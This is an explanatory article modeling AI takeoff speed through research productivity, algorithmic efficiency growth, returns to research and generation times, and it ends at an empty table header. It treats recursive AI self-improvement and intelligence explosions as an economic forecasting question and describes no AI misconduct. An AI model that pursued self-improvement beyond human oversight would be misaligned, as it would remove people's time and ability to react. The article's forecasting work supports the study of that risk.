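# How research productivity and exploration costs shape models of AI takeoff speed

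## Takeoff speed and the research that drives it

Takeoff speed is the pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so a better system can help its makers build the next one sooner. How fast this could go depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, how many resources it takes to find out which ideas work, and how much of the work still needs people and experiments. Economists and AI forecasters have modeled this process, and their estimates of how long it would take range from a few months to twenty years.

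Forecasters distinguish takeoff speed from the timeline, which is the date when powerful AI arrives. One forecaster may expect AI to match human researchers in 2045 and far surpass them by the following spring, while another may expect parity in 2028 followed by fifteen years of steady improvement. People have until powerful AI arrives to prepare for it, and a faster takeoff leaves them less time to react once the change is under way.

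Forecasters choose different start and end points for measuring takeoff speed. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought, estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Such measures can give different results for the same events, because AI could transform a few research laboratories long before it changes farming or construction. The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* on the forum LessWrong includes a prediction that takeoff will count as fast on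 some measures of output and slow on others, depending on how much weight they give to AI research.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes two camps. People in the faster camp, mostly from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, expect steady progress followed by a burst lasting 3 to 12 months. Those in the slower camp, mostly economists, expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Few people still think an overnight takeoff is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time.

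### Where AI progress comes from

Developers improve AI systems by using more computing power, better algorithms or better data. Most of this computing power goes into training, in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on examples, and into the experiments that precede it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the computing power used for training has grown four to five times a year since 2010. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports forecasts that the largest training runs could grow another 125-fold by 2030, while training methods use that computing power two to six times more efficiently each year.

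That second trend is growth in algorithmic efficiency, usually written A. When the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability halves, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues measure this growth using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They estimate how much training time a developer using current methods needs to match GPT-2's score at predicting text. Between 2019 and 2026 that time fell by a factor of 700, so on this measure A rose 700-fold, doubling about every nine months.

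Efficiency and computing power multiply, so a developer with four times the computing power and three times the efficiency can train as if it had twelve times the computing power and the old methods. Researchers call this product effective compute. One can therefore observe efficiency gains in two ways, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does: by holding capability fixed and measuring how far the required computing power falls, or by holding computing power fixed and measuring how far capability rises.

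How fast A grows is much less certain than the GPT-2 figure suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates under which the computing power needed halves every six to eight months, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a published range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The threefold figure describes pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes later training stages and tracks the models that set new lows in the computing power needed to reach a given capability level. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess for all training is about tenfold a year, with an 80%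 interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", which seems to justify such a wide interval.

Calling these gains "algorithmic" also overstates the role of new algorithms. Ho thinks that much of the measured gain comes from better data. For instance, developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power. Other gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. In Ho's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Anyone who measured A while training runs were growing might therefore credit the added efficiency to new ideas, when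 much of it came from using one old idea at a larger scale. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, and the claim about frontier models extrapolates across five more orders of magnitude.

### Good's argument and its gap

The idea that machines might improve themselves predates these measurements. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'",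 which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. In the passages reproduced by organism.earth, he also wrongly predicted that it was more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good's "unquestionably" doesn't follow from his premises, because a machine that can design a better machine need not design the next one faster. Suppose that each generation of AI researches twice as fast as the one before, and that the first redesign takes twelve months. If each redesign takes three times as much work as the last, the intervals between generations grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27. If each takes one and a half times as much work, the intervals shrink from 12 months to 9 and then 6.75. If each takes twice as much work, the interval stays at 12 months. Every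 machine builds a better successor in all three cases, as Good said, but progress speeds up only in the second.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, took up Good's paragraph and recast the problem as one about growth rates, asking what return a machine gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues address the same issue in economic terms, objecting that an intelligence explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input holds the process back.

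The objection does not refute all of Good's case, because a process can be fast even while it slows. In the unfavourable example, each interval is 1.5 times as long as the last. If a large population of AI researchers finishes the first redesign in one month, six generations take under 21 months and the last machine researches 64 times as fast as the first, which is a fast takeoff by any reasonable measure.

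### Help, automation, acceleration and infinity

Getting from "AI speeds up AI research" to "an intelligence explosion has begun" requires several separate claims, which writers on the subject often skip.

Helping with research is the weakest form of AI self-improvement. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, and Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies feed back into their own improvement to some degree. An AI research assistant can save its users a lot of time while people still do all the work that limits the pace of research.

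Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can, without human help, improve technology at least as much as human researchers could at the same cost. Laboratories might still employ people after reaching this point of full automation, because of regulation or slow adoption. Full automation also doesn't determine how fast research advances. As the earlier discussion of Good's gap showed, a fully automated laboratory can run into harder and harder problems.

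Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware. Progress that speeds up because a company doubles its staff and chips every year is therefore not evidence of it. Self-sustaining acceleration can also be temporary. For example, if the software that runs a chip wastes half of the chip's capacity, AI engineers can double the software's efficiency, but they can then improve it no further. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts, and expect them wherever AI is good at one part of the work and poor at another.

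The strongest claim is that capability grows to infinity in finite time. In the example above, redesigns took 12, 9 and 6.75 months. Continued over infinitely many generations, these intervals add up to 48 months, so the equation gives infinite capability after four years. No physical machine can do that, and economists who use such equations take the result as a sign that some limit outside the equation must eventually stop the growth. Growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity in finite time. If efficiency grows by 10% in one year, 20% in the next, 30% in the year after, and so on, growth keeps speeding up but A is still finite on every date.

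The phrase "intelligence explosion" is used for more than one of these claims. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, uses it for fast, consistent returns on self-improvement over an extended period, which is close to the everyday sense of a very large, fast, self-driven rise in capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Two people can therefore expect the same events but disagree about whether an explosion is likely.

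### Elasticity and research effort

Economists test for acceleration with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held constant. If 1% more researchers bring 0.5% more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers is 0.5.

Elasticities multiply along a chain, which makes them useful for analyzing feedback loops. In an invented example, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.5% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of discovery by 1.2%. The strength of this loop is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Existing discoveries also affect new ones directly, by supplying tools or by using up the easy ideas. If this effect adds 0.2, the total is 0.8, so each 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. Because the rate of discovery rises by a smaller percentage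 than efficiency does, percentage growth in efficiency declines. It would stay constant if the total were exactly 1 and speed up if the total were higher. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from existing data that present feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

Research effort, written R, is a single measure of the human researchers, AI researchers and experiments that go into research. Economists have a standard method for combining such inputs, which is to weight the growth of each by its share of spending. For example, a laboratory might spend 30% of its research budget on staff, 60% on computing power for experiments and 10% on running AI researchers. If it raises these inputs by 5%, 10% and 50% respectively, research effort grows by about 1.5 + 6 + 5 = 12.5%.

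The method assumes that the laboratory divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of research. This works for modest changes, but a laboratory that multiplied its AI researchers by a thousand and bought no chips for experiments would learn little about its research effort from last year's budget shares. The method is also hard to apply in practice, since Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes to running AI systems.

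### Software alone, or chips and money too

The feedback loop in Good's argument can run through software alone. AI systems that do research find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then find further algorithms. According to 80,000 Hours, the condition is that doubling research effort on algorithms, while the number of chips stays constant, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms.

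A wider feedback loop involves money. More capable AI earns revenue or attracts investors, which lets developers buy more chips to train larger models, test more ideas and run more AI workers. Other loops involve data and, eventually, robots that build chip factories and more robots. These loops are limited by how fast construction and finance can move, so people who rely on them tend to expect a slower takeoff. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for the chip loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, so the chip loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on what it earns now.

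The loops also reinforce each other. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, their strengths add after allowing for diminishing returns, so a software loop with a strength of 0.7 and economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would each fade on their own but accelerate together. Acceleration is therefore possible even if software alone can't produce an explosion.

It is uncertain whether a pure software loop can exist, because some gains appear only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips. But they add that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their training runs kept getting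 larger. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different algorithms and find them.

A software loop requires AI that is good at improving AI, while an economic loop requires AI that is useful to paying customers across many kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the narrower skills of improving AI will accelerate first, because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, and much other work gives no such clear result. If so, national output could be a late indicator of takeoff.

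Models of AI takeoff differ on three questions: whether discoveries make later ones easier or harder; how much labour, computing power and time exploration requires, including work on ideas that fail; and whether the gains stay with whoever makes them. The first two determine how fast the whole field can advance. Whether one developer can pull far ahead also depends on the third, because, as Ho observes, another laboratory can soon catch up if a breakthrough is easy to replicate.

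## When discoveries make later discoveries easier

Most recent models of AI takeoff use an equation from growth economics. Its forerunner appears in Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which explains growth as the result of research that companies fund in the hope of profit. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it, so each researcher can build on all earlier discoveries. In Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers therefore raises the stock of ideas by the same percentage every year, and doubling the number of researchers doubles that percentage.

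If that were right, growth should have accelerated as countries hired more researchers. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicts this prediction. Over the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) note in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Jones modified Romer's model to fit. Applied to AI, his equation is:

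dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, is rising. R is research effort at that moment. (The equation omits a constant that only sets the units.)

The exponent λ measures parallel returns, or how much the rate of discovery rises when more research is done at the same time. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's results and spend time coordinating, which economists call stepping on toes. At λ = 0.6, doubling research effort multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

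The exponent 1−β combines the two direct effects of past discoveries, which supply tools for new ones but also use up the easy ideas (economists call this fishing out). To see which effect wins, divide both sides of the equation by A, which turns the speed of improvement into percentage growth:

(dA/dt)/A = R^λ / A^β

With constant research effort, A's percentage growth rate falls as A grows if β is above 0, and increases if β is below 0. In Romer's model, β = 0 and λ = 1, so the growth rate stays constant.

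Values of β between 0 and 1 cause a lot of confusion. Suppose that β is 0.5 and a laboratory with a fixed staff has raised A from 1 to 4. It now adds twice as many units of efficiency a year as it did at the start, but its percentage growth rate has halved. Someone could therefore say that discoveries are getting easier or harder, depending on which of these they measure.

Growth in A can continue despite a positive β if research effort, R, keeps rising. If R grows at a steady rate, growth in A settles at the rate where R^λ and A^β rise equally fast, because any faster growth in A would make the denominator, A^β, outpace R^λ and slow A's growth. A therefore grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r = 1.5 and research effort doubles every 18 months, efficiency doubles every 12 months.

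In Jones's equation, a whole economy's long-run growth depends on growth in the number of people who can do research, and so ultimately on population growth. But other sources can drive growth for decades. In a later paper, Jones estimates that population growth supplied only about 20% of US economic growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from more education, less misallocation of resources and a rising share of people doing research. These changes can't continue forever, but AI could increase research effort without population growth.

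### Better ideas or more researchers

"Breakthroughs make later breakthroughs easier" has two meanings. The first is that past results directly help whoever does the research next. With a fixed staff, this makes progress accelerate only if β is below 0. But Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of fields from agriculture to semiconductors in which β is well above 0, so steady progress has required ever more research effort.

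Alternatively, past results may yield more researchers, or better ones. In human history, more people could think of more ways to improve farming, and better farming fed more people. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate that the world's population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth could accelerate this way even if invention got no easier for any individual farmer, as long as extra output led to more people. Population growth slowed once richer families began having fewer children.

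For AI the equivalent step is simple. Suppose AI has fully automated AI research and the number of chips stays constant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expresses the supply of AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If research effort R rises in proportion to A, we can replace R with A in the research equation:

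dA/dt = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

Percentage growth is then A^(λ−β), and there are three regimes:

- If λ is less than β, r is below 1. Growth slows as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If λ equals β, r is exactly 1. Growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
- If λ is greater than β, r is above 1. Growth speeds up without any new outside inputs, and the equation reaches infinity in finite time.

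Progress can therefore accelerate even though β is positive. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers may grow faster than the difficulty.

This derivation is weak because it assumes that R rises in proportion to A. Research effort includes experiments, and with a fixed stock of chips, the computing power for experiments can't grow in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes only cognitive labour proportional to the level of software, and holds computing power for experiments constant. How much this limit slows software progress depends on whether more cognitive labour can replace more experiments.

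A measures how little computing power it takes to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how little it takes to run one. Eth and Davidson point out that some improvements affect these unequally. If a developer can get the same performance from a model half the size, each copy needs half as much computing power to run. Training needs only a quarter as much, because the smaller model also needs half as many training examples. A therefore quadruples, while the number of researchers only doubles. If all progress were of this kind, a 1% rise in A would bring only about 0.5% more researchers, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Other improvements, such as storing a model's numbers with less precision, mainly reduce the computing power needed to run it. Eth and Davidson expect the two kinds of efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates overall.

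An improvement may also make each AI researcher smarter, so research effort, R, could rise faster than A. The general condition is that r times the percentage rise in R from a 1% rise in A must exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition of the same form, which also applies before full automation. If AI does so little of the research that a 1% rise in A raises research effort by only 0.3%, even r = 3 is slightly too low.

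### Acceleration and speed

In the simple case, R rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 0.933. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 5.6 and the third 5.2, and the infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.933), or about 90 months. The table compares this case with three others.

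| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 28 months | 32 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 45 months | 90 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 60 months | never |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 84 months | never |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. At r = 1.2, which is firmly in the accelerating regime, the ten doublings take nearly four years, and the last still takes about three months. The second doubling is less than two weeks shorter than the first, a difference that would be very hard to detect with today's measurements.

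Even a precise value of r would not be enough to determine takeoff speed, because the doubling times depend on the difference between λ and β, while r is their ratio. If we halve both exponents in the r = 1.2 case, to λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r stays the same but the time to infinity rises from 90 months to 176.

The starting speed can matter more than either. Eth and Davidson consider a world in which r is only 0.7 but the first doubling after full automation takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They ignore stepping on toes, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. With a lower λ and the same r, doubling times would grow more slowly, so progress would be faster. If the r = 0.8 case in the table began with a one-month doubling, it would finish ten doublings in 14 months, half the time the r = 2 case takes with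 its six-month first doubling.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that progress could be very fast even if it didn't accelerate after an initial jump. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise kept its shape, the world would get a decade of progress every year. The size of the initial jump therefore matters, as well as r, to anyone worried about having too little time to react.

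Whether r is above 1 still matters a lot for how far progress goes before it slows. Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* stresses how uncertain they are. Davidson and colleagues think the software loop alone has about a 50% chance of accelerating, leaving aside any human decision to slow it.

### Reactors and recalcitrance

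Writers discussed this question in words before anyone fitted these equations to AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the payoff from reinvested intelligence "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, had proposed a "proportionality thesis", under which an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. The thesis leaves out how long each design takes, so it can't determine takeoff speed.

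Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, a number called k, and dies out if k is below 1. When Fermi let the reactor run, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from the later decay of fission products, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If k had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

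The reactor example therefore shows that the length of a feedback cycle can matter far more than how far the process exceeds its threshold. The analogy to r is slightly misleading, though, because a reactor with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, while growth in the research equation is exponential at r = 1 and faster than exponential above it.

Yudkowsky set out three positions and the best-known arguments for them:

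- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If a million units of work yield the logarithm of a million, or about 14 units of improvement, adding those 14 units to the next round's work raises the yield by only one part in a million.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would gradually raise the growth rate, and no single system would contribute more than a small share. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson.
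- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short cycles).** Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans also never had the chance to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, as an AI could.

None of these arguments seems decisive. The fizzle argument is about the worst cases of search, and measured progress in AI has been much better than logarithmic in the effort spent. The combustion argument relies on a history in which better technology couldn't quickly produce more researchers, and AI might change that. The evolutionary argument is about natural selection, and engineers may find the same steps harder or easier. Yudkowsky called his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified".

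The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more compact version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled design effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If we apply this formula to efficiency, optimization power is R^λ and recalcitrance is A^(β−1), which gives the research equation again.

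In these terms, constant recalcitrance means β is 1. With a fixed team, the system then improves by the same number of units each year, so percentage growth falls. If the system does its own research and λ is also 1, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. For growth to be faster than exponential, recalcitrance has to fall as the system improves, and it has to fall faster if AI researchers duplicate each other's work.

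Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about intelligence, which is harder to put into an equation than efficiency. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that models built on A describe a "labour explosion", in which the same kind of researcher becomes cheaper and more numerous. Such a model might understate what is possible, since AI could also work on becoming smarter. It might also overstate the benefits of efficiency, because much recent progress relies on training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and unlimited efficiency might not make a system good at other tasks.

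### How long each cycle takes

In the research equation, every gain feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, train and test that system, and deploy it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that earlier models neglected it.

Suppose that in each cycle a system with efficiency A adds A² to its efficiency. Starting at 1, A grows to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after every cycle. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one cycle, when the stepwise version is at 2.

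Growth can thus reach infinity in finite time only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. If a laboratory's redesigns take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, halving each time, it could complete any number of them within 24 months. A second laboratory's redesigns might take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12/n months. The first two redesigns take the same time in both laboratories, so they don't show which schedule a laboratory is following. But the second series has no finite sum, and a hundred redesigns would take more than five years.

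For the same reason, measuring whether r is above or below 1 today can't settle whether growth is heading for infinity, which depends on the whole future path. Such measurements are still evidence, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests also tracking how fast generation times are falling, and perhaps requiring AI companies to report them.

Each new generation of a technology probably takes some minimum time to develop. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving pre-training takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that manages its instructions and tools, in seconds, but this changes so little of the system that the gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains can also shorten training runs, so improving pre-training need not always take months.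 That seems right, although developers would still need time to test a new system and find out what it can do.

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a ratio for judging how much a delay matters. It divides the strength of the feedback from AI capability to research by the rate at which research gets harder. The feedback counts only to the extent that gains survive the development process and reach the next system. When research is fully automated on fixed hardware and capability is measured as the logarithm of A, the ratio equals r.

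Suppose a small improvement puts a laboratory slightly ahead of its expected path. This head start grows over later development cycles if the ratio is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. However much research the laboratory does, the head start can't multiply by more than that ratio per cycle. At a ratio of 1.2 and a cycle of six months, it would take almost two years to double. Extra staff and chips would speed up overall progress, but they couldn't make the head start grow faster than this limit without shortening the cycle.

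The case against literally infinite growth is strong, but it has little bearing on how dangerous the growth could be. A process with a fixed three-month cycle could still multiply efficiency by a huge factor within two years. In practice, the danger depends on how many times efficiency doubles before something stops the acceleration.

### Ceilings and growth spurts

Every accelerating process eventually meets a limit, so Davidson and colleagues describe acceleration as one part of an S-curve, which steepens and then flattens. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible causes of the flattening. Physics may limit how much intelligence a given amount of matter and energy can support. Well before that, silicon chips or neural networks may reach their best possible performance, or a system may lack training data for skills that people rarely write down. Intelligence explosions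 at different laboratories could therefore end at different levels.

Acceleration can end long before progress does. In Burtsev's model, the difficulty of research is inversely proportional to the number of efficiency doublings left before the ceiling. For example, the ceiling might be 20 doublings away and the ratio of feedback to difficulty might start at 2. If the strength of the feedback stays the same, ten doublings will double the difficulty and reduce the ratio to 1. Self-amplification stops at that point, with efficiency about a thousand times its starting level and another thousandfold gain still available. A new kind of architecture could move the ceiling and start the process again.

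A minimum generation time would slow growth in a different way. If each generation multiplies A by the same factor and takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential, though at a much higher rate than human researchers could sustain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers this sequence plausible: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration as AI takes over research, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. In this sequence, growth accelerates mainly during the transition to full automation, whereas in the r > 1 argument it keeps accelerating afterwards.

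Acceleration can also fade because AI improves only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process made of two necessary components whose computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two components, overall efficiency follows this equation:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

As A2 rises toward infinity, A approaches A1, its upper limit. Suppose the first component needs 10 units of computing power and the second needs 90, and that AI can improve only the second. Halving the computing power the second component needs reduces the total from 100 units to 55. The next three halvings bring it to 32.5, 21.3 and 15.6. However good AI becomes at this work, the total can't fall below 10, so overall efficiency can rise at most tenfold.

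The acceleration ends much earlier than that. A 1% improvement in the second component raises overall efficiency by 1% times that component's share of the total cost, and this share keeps shrinking. Suppose AI does all the research, research effort rises in proportion to A, and the second component has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, which gives it an r of 3. Even with these high returns, growth in overall efficiency stops speeding up when the second component's share falls to 75%. At that point, its cost has dropped from 90 units to 30, and overall efficiency is only 2.5 times its starting level.

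A growth spurt could therefore look like the start of an intelligence explosion to researchers at the time. They would see AI making real discoveries, efficiency rising faster each month, and an estimated r far above 1 on the tasks where AI was working. To tell whether the growth would last, they would need to know what share of the remaining cost AI could not yet reduce.

A spurt can continue if AI starts to improve the neglected component before that component dominates the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where verifying results takes few resources, such as in making trained models run faster. They expect it to help least where verification takes many resources, as with new architectures, which a developer may have to test by training a large model.

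## Measuring diminishing returns in AI research

Researchers cannot observe λ or β directly, so they infer them from records of a field's research effort and progress. The simplest method yields only their ratio, r. In the research equation, when research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort therefore gives r.

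### The ratio method

Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. The derivation takes two lines:

g_A = R^λ / A^β, which is constant when growth is steady

λ × g_R = β × g_A, so r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

The second line follows because R^λ must grow at the same rate as A^β, and R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, while A^β grows β times as fast as A.

The method fails when growth isn't steady, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow at different rates. Suppose a laboratory stops expanding, so g_R is zero. Its efficiency still rises, though more slowly each year, and dividing by zero makes the returns look infinite. The method can also understate returns. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1, and effort and efficiency have both been growing by 10% a year. If the laboratory starts doubling its effort every year, efficiency at first still grows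 by about 10% a year, so the ratio drops below 0.2 although r is still 1. In general, the ratio understates r while efficiency growth is speeding up and overstates it while efficiency growth is slowing down.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend the ratio only for rough estimates. With plenty of data, they prefer to fit the whole research equation. They add random noise to it, including occasional jumps, and choose the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. With little data, they start from a wide range of possible values and narrow it using the available observations.

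Steady growth allows an accurate estimate of the ratio λ/β, but not of λ and β separately. If effort and efficiency have both grown exponentially, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 fit the record exactly as well as λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, even though the two pairs imply very different takeoff speeds. Studies of other fields offer some evidence about λ. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which suggests that λ is well below 1.

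### Moore's law and the wider economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that research gets harder. It defines research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its effective number of researchers. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers multiplies, each researcher must be contributing less.

Bloom and colleagues applied this method to individual companies and products and to whole industries, in fields including agriculture, medicine and computing. Their most famous case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They report the same pattern "everywhere we look".

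The ratio method suggests that an 18-fold increase in researchers does not rule out acceleration. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank EIG, starts the comparison in 1971. Over about 45 years, chip density doubled about 22 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, which puts r, the ratio of the two, above 5. Each doubling of density needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and each doubling of density had doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated.

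Estimates of r for the American economy as a whole are very different. Economists measure an economy's technology by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. Erdil and colleagues report that this grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research inputs grew by 5.15%, so the ratio method gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate is similar, at about 0.32.

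Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole equation to the same data and obtained an r of 0.25, but they doubt that the data can support any such estimate. Productivity and research inputs rose together so closely that the 67 annual observations contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent ones would. They couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (λ = 0). When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean that extra researchers slowed progress. The low r is therefore convincing only if one already believes, for other reasons, that this measure of research effort drives productivity.

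Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* also disputes the wider conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. Research surely has some effect on productivity, but so do schooling and how an economy allocates its resources. National productivity is therefore a weak guide to how hard it is to improve a particular technology.

### Returns in software

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, is a closer comparison with AI and has unusually detailed records. Erdil and colleagues inferred its efficiency from its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and treated each gain of about 99 points as a doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's shared testing platform.

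Fitting the whole equation gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83 (standard error 0.15). Returns in computer chess are probably below 1, though 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. The ratio method would have given 2.4, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by only 23%. With the fitted r, 23% annual growth in testing would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Part of the difference came from a jump in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The ratio method counts one-time gains like this as a lasting return to effort.

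Even the better estimate could be wrong, because contributors may run more tests when the engine seems promising. Progress would then increase effort as well as result from it, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to separate the two effects.

For four other kinds of software, they had little more than an average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on each subject. Before using the data they allowed r almost any positive value, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. The data narrowed the range considerably:

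| Field | Efficiency doubles every | r by the ratio method | Median r after fitting | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
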